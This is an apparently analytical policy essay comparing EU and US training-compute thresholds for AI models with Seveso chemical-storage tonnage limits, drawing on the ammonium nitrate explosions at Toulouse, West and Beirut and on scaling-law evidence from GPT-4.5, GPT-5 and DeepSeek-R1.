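The most important difference is in the left-hand column, where a lower-tier chemical site must already take measures against major accidents, while the lower AI duties are mostly about paperwork and copyright. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 53* requires a provider to document how it tested the model and what it found, but does not require a test for dangerous capabilities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them in addition to meeting the general duties. For major hazards, the 10^25 line is therefore more like Seveso's lower tier than its upper one, because it is where safety regulation starts.

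Article 55 also has no equivalent of Seveso's external emergency plan. A model has no surrounding area to plan for, but authorities could presumably plan for a particular kind of AI-assisted attack.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its parameters and certain other information, do not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other firms. This exemption does not cover models above the upper threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is above it, so it does not matter whether Meta's licence is open enough to qualify.

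Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so Meta has more time for Llama 3.1 405B than it would for a new model of the same size. For newer models, the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, up to 3% of a firm's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, mainly gave firms more time to prepare for the duties on high-risk AI systems. It did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models, according to the legal briefings website Mondaq. The AI Act Service Desk's text, which includes the amendments in force on 27 July 2026, still has the 10^25 threshold and marks no change to Article 51 or Article 53.

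### The American line at 10^26

American laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and Llama 3.1 405B does not reach it. The state laws combine this threshold with a test of the developer's revenue.

| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (federal) | Above 10^26 | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million for the fullest duties | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
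| RAISE Act (New York) | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Seveso has no revenue test, and one would be odd, because a tank of chlorine is equally dangerous whatever its owner's revenue. The revenue test for AI developers spares small firms the cost of compliance. Few of them could afford a 10^26 run, which would cost about $70 million at the price Heim and Koessler assumed for smaller runs. But a start-up with wealthy investors and hardly any customers could pay for one and still fall below the revenue line, though its low revenue would not make its model any less capable.

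The executive order also required cloud companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networks faster than 100 gigabits per second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). At full speed, a cluster of that size could complete 10^26 operations in about 12 days. This requirement was the part of American policy closest to Seveso, because it applied to a physical installation and its capacity, whether or not anyone had yet trained a model there.

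### How many models are above 10^25

Estimates of how many AI models exceed 10^25 FLOP are much rougher than the Commission's count of Seveso sites. In 2025 Erben and colleagues projected the cumulative number for three dates, the last in August 2026, with uncertainty ranges that together ran from 25 to 2,007 models. Bertuzzi's "tens of models" in 2026 and Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028 both fall near the bottom of that range.

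An official list of general-purpose models with systemic risk would help, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish one and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Even a complete list would differ slightly from a count of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, because the Commission can add a model below that threshold and can accept a provider's argument that a model above it poses no systemic risk.

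### Stored chemicals and spent computation

The distributor in the previous section could leave the scope of Seveso by selling some of its toxic liquid. Meta cannot similarly reduce the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, because the 3.8 × 10^25 operations have already taken place. Deleting half of the model's parameters might make it much less capable, but its training compute would stay the same.

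The total can still rise after release, because the European Commission regards any later development by the same provider as part of the same model's life. If a provider uses another 10^23 operations to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, the model's total rises even if the training makes it safer. This is as if a chemical site moved closer to the upper tier every time it repaired a valve. Erben and colleagues nevertheless advise against excluding safety training from the count, because it is hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable, and some techniques do both. They are probably right, and the distortion is small for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, since 10^23 operations are less than 0.3% of its total.

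Tonnage measures how much of a chemical is on a site and could escape, whereas training compute measures how much computation went into making a model. Classifying models by training compute is somewhat like classifying explosives by the energy used to produce them. That energy might be a reasonable guide to the size of the explosion if every factory worked in the same way, but it would become less reliable as some factories grew more efficient.

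Training compute has one practical advantage as a measure, which is that a model's total never falls. A provider has to watch for only one crossing of the threshold and cannot bring the model back under it for an inspection. A chemical site, by contrast, can move in and out of a tier as its stock changes.

### A site and a copy

Seveso regulates individual sites, and the people most at risk usually live nearby. An operator that wants to store the same amount of chlorine at a second site has to buy more, and that site is counted separately.

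Copying Llama 3.1 405B requires no further training, so its training compute is 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations whether it sits unused on one computer or runs on thousands. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to a model's reach, roughly how widely people use it, but the 10^25 threshold doesn't account for this. The same presumption applies to two models trained with the same compute, even if one has a hundred million users and the other has none. This difference in use mostly affects risk, but arguably also affects hazard, because a thousand copies working at once can do more than one.

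Copying also weakens some of the duties. The operator of a chemical site can see that stolen chlorine is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, which is a good reason for the Act to require cybersecurity. Protection against theft achieves very little for a model that anyone can download. An authority can close a dangerous chemical site and have the tanks emptied, but if an evaluation later found a serious danger in Llama 3.1 405B, Meta could only stop distributing it and would have no practical way to recover the copies people already had.

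### Checking the figure

A Seveso inspector who doubts an operator's figures can look at the tanks. Anyone who downloads Llama 3.1 405B can count its parameters, but cannot tell from the file how many tokens Meta used to train it or how long the chips ran. Checking its training compute is therefore more like auditing a company's accounts than inspecting a warehouse.

Ansari finds that when the EU, the US and the UK use compute figures, they rely on developers to report them. None of the three has an independent technical way to check that the figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant training run.

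Some checks are possible without new technology. Erben and colleagues suggest asking providers for estimates by both methods and looking for discrepancies. If Meta had reported 9 × 10^24 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, just under the threshold, that figure would have implied only 16 days of training on its 16,384 chips at 40% utilisation. Evidence that the cluster had been busy for more than two months would then need explaining. There might be an innocent explanation, such as several smaller runs or a long series of failed experiments. The check is also of little use if both sets of figures come from the same provider. Erben and colleagues also recommend investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, and protecting employees who expose false figures.

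Cloud companies could supply independent evidence, because they already record chip-hours and chip types for billing. Ansari rates this as possible now. These records would not help with a developer that owns its chips, or one that spreads a training run across several cloud companies. Electricity use can show that a large cluster is running, but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Software that classifies computing work has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though only when nobody was trying to disguise it.

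A tamper-resistant meter on each chip would come closest to letting an inspector check training compute as directly as the contents of a chemical tank. H100s already have counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a developer determined to cheat. Purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to become widespread. Training compute will therefore be harder to verify than tonnage for most of the coming decade, at least where the developer owns the hardware.

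The Commission's first formal enforcement step was a request for documents. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August 2026 the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent questions to developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The office sent a second set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Providers can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers, and the office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. An evaluation would give direct evidence of what the model can do, but would not establish how much computation was used to train it.

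## Ammonium nitrate at Toulouse, West and Beirut, and how harm grows with tonnage

Ammonium nitrate is a cheap salt that farmers use as fertiliser and mining companies use to make explosives. It has caused some of the worst industrial explosions on record, including three this century, at Toulouse in France, West in Texas and the port of Beirut. The stocks that exploded ranged from tens of tonnes to possibly thousands, so the three accidents offer a rough test of whether a chemical's hazard rises with its tonnage.

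### Three explosions

On 21 September 2001 a pile of rejected ammonium nitrate detonated in a shed at the AZF fertiliser plant, about 3 km from the centre of Toulouse. The French Ministry of Sustainable Development's *Explosion in the AZF fertilizer plant* (2013) estimates that between 20 and 120 tonnes detonated, with the force of 20 to 40 tonnes of TNT. The shed held roughly 400 tonnes, according to Dechy, Gaston and Salvi's *First lessons of the Toulouse ammonium nitrate disaster* (2004). The blast killed 31 people, nine of them outside the chemical plants, and damaged more than 25,000 homes. Windows broke up to 7 km away.

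The AZF plant was heavily regulated. Seveso II applied to it, and inspectors visited about twice a year, most recently four months before the explosion. Its safety studies covered dozens of accident scenarios but left out a detonation of ammonium nitrate, because one seemed unlikely from past experience. The emergency plan therefore didn't provide for it.

West is a town of about 2,800 people. On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, which sold supplies to farmers, and the ammonium nitrate stored there exploded about 20 minutes after the first reports of the fire. *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the federal body that investigates such accidents, estimates that the building held 36 to 54 tonnes and that about 27 tonnes detonated, with the force of about 11 tonnes of TNT. Fifteen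 people died, twelve of them emergency responders, and more than 260 were injured.

American rules applied to much smaller stocks than the Seveso rules do, but regulators barely enforced them at West. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, had a storage standard for stocks of 1,000 pounds (less than half a tonne) or more. It had last inspected the site in 1985. A separate security rule required the company to report its nitrate to the Department of Homeland Security. The company held about 60 times the reporting threshold but had not reported its stock, and the department did not know about it until it exploded.

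The Beirut ammonium nitrate came off a ship that reached the port in November 2013, where a legal dispute kept it from leaving, according to Reuters' *FBI probe shows amount of chemicals in Beirut blast was a fraction* (2021). Officials put the amount at 2,750 tonnes. It stayed in warehouse 12 for about six years, until a fire there set it off on 4 August 2020. SBS's *Lebanon's prime minister was warned about chemical dump* reports that just over two weeks before the explosion, security officials had warned the president and prime minister that the stock could destroy the capital.

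The Beirut explosion killed more than 200 people and left 300,000 homeless, according to Middle East Eye's *FBI says chemicals in Beirut blast only a fraction of original shipment*. Human Rights Watch's *They Killed Us from the Inside* (2021) found that the blast damaged over half the city, and described decades of mismanagement and corruption at the port.

| | West, 2013 | Toulouse, 2001 | Beirut, 2020 |
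|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrate in the building | 36–54 t | About 400 t | Up to about 2,750 t |
| Force in TNT | About 11 t | 20–40 t | 300–1,100 t |
| Deaths | 15 | 31 | More than 200 |
| Surroundings | Town of 2,800 | Large city, 3 km from centre | Port of a capital city |
| Oversight beforehand | Storage rules, barely enforced | Seveso II, frequent inspections | Warnings without removal |

The bigger the stock in the building, the more people died.

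### Distance and the cube root

A blast wave spreads its energy through an expanding dome of air. The dome's volume grows with the cube of its radius, so doubling the radius leaves an eighth as much energy for each cubic metre. An explosion therefore needs eight times the energy to produce the same pressure at twice the distance. This is cube-root scaling:

R2/R1 = (M2/M1)^(1/3)

R is the distance at which the blast reaches a chosen pressure, and M is the mass of explosive. Ten times the mass gives about 2.2 times the distance, and a thousand times the mass gives ten times the distance. Area grows with the square of distance, so eight times the mass affects four times the area.

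Harm therefore grows more slowly than tonnage. If an operator split one stock into eight equal ones at separate sites and all eight exploded, together they would affect twice the area the original would have. Splitting the stock makes the worst single accident much smaller but creates more places where something can go wrong. Seveso's summation rule adds shares of a limit in proportion and does not account for this.

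Toulouse is the reference point because experts worked out the blast pressures there. French safety studies use 140 millibars of extra pressure as the threshold for lethal effects and 50 millibars as the threshold for permanent injury. The French Ministry of Sustainable Development puts the lethal threshold at 280 to 350 metres from the Toulouse explosion and the injury threshold at 680 to 860 metres. The table below scales the midpoint of each range to the other two explosions, based on an assumed force of 30 tonnes of TNT at Toulouse.

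| Explosion | TNT equivalent | 140 millibars | 50 millibars |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 11 t | 230 m | 560 m |
| Toulouse | 30 t | 315 m | 770 m |
| Beirut, lower estimate | 500 t | 800 m | 2.0 km |
| Beirut, higher estimate | 1,000 t | 1.0 km | 2.5 km |

The figures for West match the damage well. An apartment block, a nursing home and an intermediate school stood about 140 to 170 metres from the plant, well inside the 140-millibar distance, and the high school was 385 metres away. All four were damaged so badly that the town demolished them. The middle school, about 610 metres away and just beyond the 50-millibar distance, was seriously damaged but could be repaired.

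The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because CSB's consultants had estimated the force of the explosion partly from the damage to buildings. Army engineers who worked from the crater got 4.5 to 9.8 tonnes of TNT. Their lowest figure is less than half the consultants' estimate but shortens the distances by only about a quarter, because distance scales with the cube root of the explosive mass. For the same reason, an inspector who miscounted a stock by a factor of two would misjudge the reach of an explosion by only 26%.

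If population density were the same around all three sites, deaths would grow with the area affected. The 31 deaths at Toulouse would then imply about 16 at West and between 200 and 320 at Beirut, which is close to the actual tolls. Some of this agreement must be luck. Most of the dead at West were responders who had gone towards the fire, and the explosion came just before 8 pm, when the intermediate school was empty. An explosion a few hours earlier might have killed far more people than the one at Toulouse.

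The lethal-effects threshold also left out some deaths. At Toulouse, a student died about 500 metres from the explosion when a concrete structure collapsed, and two people died in a vehicle workshop at 380 metres. Collapsing buildings and flying glass kill people at blast pressures that the human body would otherwise survive.

Tonnage is a looser guide to the reach of a toxic gas leak, such as a chlorine leak, than to that of an explosion. The total in the tank matters less than how quickly it escapes, and who breathes the gas depends on the wind. A steady leak forms a plume that widens sideways and upwards as it drifts, so its concentration falls very roughly with the square of the distance. Under that simplification, four times the leak rate doubles the distance at which the gas is dangerous, whereas doubling the reach of an explosion takes eight times the mass.

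### How much of a stock explodes

These distances depend on the force of the explosion, which investigators could estimate only afterwards. Beforehand, a regulator knows at best how many tonnes are stored. Scaling from Toulouse by the tonnes in the building gives a 50-millibar distance of about 370 metres at West and 1.5 km at Beirut. Both distances are too short by between a quarter and two fifths, which isn't bad for such a crude measure.

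Tonnage is a much worse guide to harm when the whole site is counted, as it is under Seveso. AZF's permitted stores included 15,000 tonnes of loose solid nitrate, 15,000 tonnes in sacks and 1,200 tonnes in hot solution. That is about 11 times the Beirut shipment, so on tonnage alone Toulouse should have been by far the worst of the three disasters. None of those stocks exploded, even though a building that housed nitrate collapsed. At West, a railcar with another 91 tonnes overturned in the blast and didn't detonate either.

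The share of the ammonium nitrate that exploded at Beirut is disputed. The FBI estimated that about 552 tonnes exploded, a fifth of the original shipment, and thought it illogical that the whole shipment was still there. Reuters quotes a senior Lebanese official who suggested that thieves had taken some of the rest or that the blast had thrown part of it out to sea.

The FBI's figure of 552 tonnes is hard to reconcile with most measurements of the explosion. *Explosion analysis from images* (2020) compares independent estimates from videos, seismic signals, the crater and visible damage, which mostly fall between 300 and 1,100 tonnes of TNT. Chemistry World's *New analysis puts more accurate figure on size* (2021) reports a later result of around 1,000 tonnes. The engineering consultancy Exponent found in experiments that nitrate mixed with fuel oil, a commercial explosive, had at most about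 0.6 times the force of the same weight of TNT. At that rate, 552 tonnes would be equivalent to about 330 tonnes of TNT, near the bottom of the range. Fireworks or other chemicals may have added something, but the higher estimates make more sense if much more of the shipment exploded.

Even the TNT equivalent is a simplification. *Beirut explosion* (2020) cites an analysis which found that the blast was weaker near the centre than a TNT explosion of the same energy and slightly stronger further away, so the equivalent tonnage varies with distance from the centre.

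How much of a pile detonates depends largely on its condition. Clean fertiliser pellets are difficult to detonate in the open, but heat and contamination make the nitrate less stable, and confinement helps pressure build up. At West, the fire heated the nitrate and may have contaminated it with soot. The CSB concluded that the construction of the plywood storage bins and the lack of sprinklers plausibly contributed to the detonation.

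No long fire preceded the explosion at Toulouse. Court-appointed experts concluded in 2006 that workers had accidentally tipped a few dozen kilograms of a swimming-pool chemical, mixed with 500 kilograms of nitrate, onto the main pile about 20 minutes before the explosion. The inquiries never agreed on the cause, but if the experts were right, the pool chemical set off the explosion, and a count of nitrate would not have included it.

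Location accounts for much of the remaining difference in harm. The town of West had grown towards the fertiliser company over several decades, and Toulouse had grown around the AZF plant. This growth put more people within reach of an explosion without adding to the amount of ammonium nitrate stored. The CSB found that 19 of the 40 facilities in Texas storing more than about 4.5 tonnes of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate were within half a mile of a school, hospital or nursing home.

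### Four limits for one substance

After Toulouse, the French government pressed for a lower Seveso threshold for ammonium nitrate. At the time, Seveso II had two entries for it, one with lower and upper limits of 350 and 2,500 tonnes and the other with limits of 1,250 and 5,000 tonnes. In December 2003 the EU amended Seveso II with Directive 2003/105/EC, which added an entry for rejected material and another for certain fertilisers containing less nitrate. Seveso III has kept all four entries.

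| Type of ammonium nitrate | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Compound fertilisers that can keep decomposing by themselves once heated | 5,000 t | 10,000 t |
| Fertiliser grade | 1,250 t | 5,000 t |
| Technical grade, including material for explosives | 350 t | 2,500 t |
| Rejected or returned material, and fertilisers that fail a detonation test | 10 t | 50 t |

The entries depend on nitrogen content, combustible content and test results. For instance, technical-grade nitrate with more than 28% nitrogen may contain at most 0.2% combustible substances. The European Parliament and Council give rejected material the same limits as high explosives, 10 and 50 tonnes.

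The 400 tonnes in the Toulouse shed would now be eight times the upper-tier limit. FABIG's *AZF (Azote de France) fertilizer factory, Toulouse, France, 21 September 2001* notes that the store was authorised to hold 500 tonnes. The new limit would not have changed the plant's status, because AZF also had more than 6,000 tonnes of ammonia, and the upper-tier limit for ammonia in today's directive is 200 tonnes. But the new limit covers smaller sites that store rejected nitrate and little else, and it means operators should treat the material as an explosive. If AZF's safety studies had treated it as one, they would have had to consider a detonation.

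Differences in explosive energy alone cannot explain the spread between the limits. The fertiliser-grade limit is 125 times the limit for rejected material. If both amounts detonated completely and with equal efficiency, the fertiliser blast would produce a given pressure at five times the distance, and so over 25 times the area. For the two limits to represent the same expected damage, rejected material would have to be about 25 times as likely to detonate. That ratio may be about right, or even too low, but it is a judgement about likelihood, so Seveso's tonnages here, as with petrol, reflect risk as well as hazard.

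Material can also move between entries without changing weight. A dealer with 60 tonnes of good fertiliser holds about 5% of the lower-tier limit. If customers return it because it no longer meets the specification, the same 60 tonnes puts the dealer in the upper tier.

The stock at West shows how much depends on this classification. Including the railcar, the company had at most about 145 tonnes of nitrate. If that had passed the European detonation test, it would have been less than 12% of the lower-tier limit. Adding the company's 15 tonnes of ammonia, as a fraction of its own limit, would have brought the total to about 0.42, and Seveso applies at 1. If the nitrate had failed the test, it would have been almost three times the upper-tier limit.

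The Beirut warehouse's classification under Seveso would have depended just as much on grade. A stock of 2,750 tonnes would be in the lower tier as fertiliser and in the upper tier as technical-grade nitrate. If only about 552 tonnes remained, as the FBI estimated, a fertiliser classification would have put the warehouse outside Seveso. The transport exemption for temporary storage would hardly have covered nitrate kept in a warehouse for six years.

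### Where the tonnages came from

Lists of threshold quantities are older than the first Seveso Directive. After an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, the British government set up an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. In its first report in 1976, the committee proposed that sites with more than certain quantities of dangerous substances should notify the authorities. A similar list became the basis of the European system.

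Annex I of the current directive gives its quantities without showing any calculations. Judgement probably played a large part in setting them. Nearly all are round numbers, and the same pair of limits, 10 and 50 tonnes, applies to high explosives, flammable gases and the more dangerous self-reactive chemicals, which cause harm in quite different ways. Separate calculations would be very unlikely to produce the same two figures each time.

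The ratio of the upper-tier limit to the lower-tier limit is also inconsistent. It is 2, 4, about 7 and 5 for the four types of ammonium nitrate, and 10 for hydrogen. If the upper tier were meant to start where an explosion could reach twice as far, the ratio would always be 8.

The limits are not necessarily arbitrary. Experts can have a good sense of which substances are more dangerous without being able to justify 350 tonnes over 300, and round numbers are easier to remember and enforce. Calculations may also have informed the bands. But the ammonium nitrate limits changed after a disaster and a political campaign for stricter ones, so treating them as purely scientific results would be a mistake. Seveso's list fits the Canadian ideal of equal harm at every threshold only roughly, if at all.

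### An upper bound on the damage

Tonnage indicates the most harm an explosion could do much better than it predicts whether one will happen. According to Exponent, stored ammonium nitrate has exploded in past accidents with 0.1 to 0.4 times the force of the same weight of TNT. At the top of that range, 10 tonnes would produce a blast pressure of 50 millibars about 390 metres away. A stock of that size could not do the damage the Beirut stock did, whatever set it off. If all 30,000 tonnes of solid nitrate at AZF had exploded together, the same pressure would have reached about 5.7 km, well beyond the centre of Toulouse. A large stock is therefore worth watching closely even if it is very unlikely to explode.

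The likelihood of a detonation depends mostly on how people handle the nitrate. In 1921, workers at Oppau in Germany used explosives to loosen a hardened pile of fertiliser, and the pile detonated, killing 561 people. Workers at Tessenderlo in Belgium made the same mistake about twenty years later, killing several hundred people. In the United States, 1,351 facilities had reported stocks of ammonium nitrate above the security thresholds by March 2014. CSB found no evidence that nitrate had ever detonated at an American facility that complied with OSHA's storage standard, although it considered the standard too weak. The standard allowed wooden bins and required sprinklers only for bagged nitrate in amounts above 2,500 American tons, so the West facility could have complied fully without sprinklers.

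## GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and how capability grows with training compute

The reach of an explosion grows with the cube root of the explosive's mass. AI researchers have a similar rule, called a scaling law, for how a model improves with training compute. It is based on measurements of past training runs rather than simple geometry. It describes how well a model predicts text, but regulators want to know how much harm a model could do.

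A compute threshold rests on three assumptions: that more training compute makes a model more capable in general, that a more capable model is better at dangerous tasks, and that being better at those tasks leads to more harm. Two models from 2025 complicate even the first. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5, an earlier model that probably took more compute to train. R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, did very well in mathematics with less than half the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

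### Scaling laws

A language model in training assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over the text. The loss would be 0 if the model always gave the correct token a probability of 1, and about 2.1 if it always gave that token a probability of one in eight.

Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, roughly according to the formula

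L = E + A / C^b

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find A and b by fitting the curve to the results of training runs. The exponent b is small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would reduce the avoidable part of the loss by about 11%, and halving that part would take about a million times the compute. By comparison, doubling the distance an explosion reaches takes only eight times the mass.

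Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, cite a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly went with lower loss. Heim and Koessler warn that scaling laws are observations about past models. The pattern could weaken if developers started building models differently or the main training run came to matter less.

Training with ten times as much compute improves a model's predictions by only 11%, but a small improvement in prediction can make a big difference to what a model can do. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task 12% of the time. At 97% per step, it will finish 54% of the time. Someone who recorded only finished tasks would see a sudden jump in ability, although the model had improved gradually. Heim and Koessler think that apparent jumps arise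 in this way, and add that it is hard to find the gradual measure that would have predicted a particular jump. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, though in several of those cases performance recovered in even larger models.

### Overall scores and single tasks

Loss matters to a regulator only as a sign of what the model can do. Erben and colleagues find that compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks, which is enough to roughly predict scores on existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For any one task, they find that compute isn't a reliable guide and that the choice of training technique may matter more.

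Their example is GSM8K, a standard test of mathematical reasoning. Models used to need about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Researchers then raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% with specialised training on high-quality synthetic data, which took only about 2% as much compute as the original training. A model a tenth as large reached 63% with similar techniques. Such small models still seem to lack the ability of larger ones to reason across many subjects, so they got better at the test without becoming much more capable in general.

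Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, took models with known training compute and estimated that compute from their benchmark scores alone. It made each estimate using a curve fitted to the other models. On average, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2.

| Model | Actual training compute | Estimate from benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
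| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

A factor of 2.2 is fairly good for a quantity that ranges over many powers of ten, and it supports the view that compute roughly tracks general capability. But it is close to a best case, because Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also left out "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, because their scores may relate differently to compute. Even with these restrictions, Qwen-2.5 72B performed like a model above the EU's 10^25 threshold, though its training compute was below it.

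The weaker link between compute and performance on single tasks is more worrying, because a dangerous capability, such as finding a flaw in the software that runs a power station, is a single task or a small group of them. A threshold therefore works only if compute predicts particular abilities well, and Erben and colleagues find that it predicts these least reliably.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Until 2025, OpenAI used roughly a hundred times as much compute for each new whole-numbered GPT model as for the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5's main training run would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue this pattern. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. GPT-5 was still better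 at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

The explanation is how OpenAI divided the compute between pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the main run, a model learns to predict text. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the software strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. Most developers once used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, reasoning models showed that extra post-training could achieve much more than developers had thought.

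Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. A developer might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would give the same performance. This cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million and the compute by about 90%. The exact saving depends on the benchmark, and Epoch AI had limited data.

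OpenAI could in principle have applied these techniques to GPT-4.5, or to something bigger. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the post-training data and the spare compute for experiments, and faced competitive pressure to release something soon. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer, believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic.

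GPT-4.5 did about as well as expected for its training compute, so its results don't show that extra compute had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow looked at eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta had released within eight months. Because they were so close in date, they probably shared much the same methods. tmychow applied their trend to GPT-4 to predict how a model with ten times its compute would perform, and GPT-4.5 matched or slightly exceeded that prediction. This is one blogger's extrapolation, but it fits the rest of the evidence. More compute brings more capability among models built in the same way, but GPT-5 was built differently.

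The comparison is hard to quantify because OpenAI hasn't published either model's training compute. Estimates for GPT-4.5 vary by a factor of about nine. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The blogger assumes GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which implies about 2 × 10^26 if Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right. An estimate in *How to update if pre-training is dead*, on the forum LessWrong, implies between 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26. All of these are above the EU threshold, so GPT-4.5's legal status isn't in doubt. But Epoch AI derived the lowest figure from benchmark scores, so using it to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular.

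GPT-5 was also part of a longer trend. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI, while the compute of the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year, a rate that would multiply it by more than 50 over the same period. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on this index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before, roughly when reasoning models arrived. In GPT-4's day, Transformer could defend thresholds by pointing out that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, but this was no longer true by 2025.

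The savings from post-training could not continue for long at the same pace. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute after eight months, and further growth at that rate would greatly increase the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute to train than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 has since come out, but there appears to be no public estimate of training compute for it or for the other closed frontier models of 2026, meaning those whose developers keep the parameters private.

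GPT-5 may have used less compute than GPT-4.5 only in its final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, much of it on experiments. The European Commission's guidelines do not count such experiments towards the threshold, so a firm can use a great deal of compute to discover a more efficient training method and have only the smaller final run counted.

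### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek has disclosed more than OpenAI. Its V3 model, on which R1 is built, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb used for Llama 3.1 405B gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then post-trained V3 into a reasoning model, R1. Erben and colleagues estimate that this post-training took about 20% of R1's total compute. If V3's training was the other 80%, the total is about 4.1 × 10^24, still well below 10^25.

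DeepSeek reports that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, against 79.2% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. At the start of 2025, o1 was among the best models in the world. Epoch AI's list speculatively places it above 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, two models with nearly the same results in mathematics were on opposite sides of the threshold.

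R1's post-training also shows how much operations can vary in value. It took about 0.8 × 10^24 operations, and Erben and colleagues judge that it improved reasoning far more than its share of the compute would suggest. They caution that R1 is a single example. The AI Act counts an operation in post-training the same as one in pre-training, much as Seveso counts every tonne of chlorine in a tank equally. This makes sense for chlorine because the tonnes are interchangeable.

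In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually used about 1% as much, and at most about 14% in the largest language-model case they knew of. For R1 the figure would be about 25%. Erben and colleagues say they wouldn't have expected such a shift a year earlier. The EU avoided this mistake by counting compute from both stages, although this doesn't change whether R1 meets the threshold.

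### The same capability for less compute

GPT-5 and R1 illustrate algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It improves as developers find cleaner data and better model designs and training methods. Developers also train some small models on the answers of larger ones, a technique called distillation, so the small models benefit from training that someone else has already done.

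In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, tracked the best model with fewer than 13 billion parameters each day on a public leaderboard of models that anyone can download. In about two years, the typical top score for models of this size rose from 39% to 77%.

Estimates of the overall rate vary widely. Some researchers find that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year, others about 6, and one estimate ranges from 16 to 60. The results depend partly on which measure of capability researchers hold fixed. Measuring how well models predict text will miss most of what post-training adds. Using a few benchmarks will include those gains but may exaggerate progress if developers have trained for those benchmarks.

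If the compute required falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 needs 10^25 / g^3 FLOP in 2026. The table shows the result for each estimate of g, with compute priced at $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, as Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024.

| Yearly reduction | Compute needed in 2026 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | $260,000 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 | $32,000 |
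| 16 times | 2.4 × 10^21 | $1,700 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^19 | $32 |

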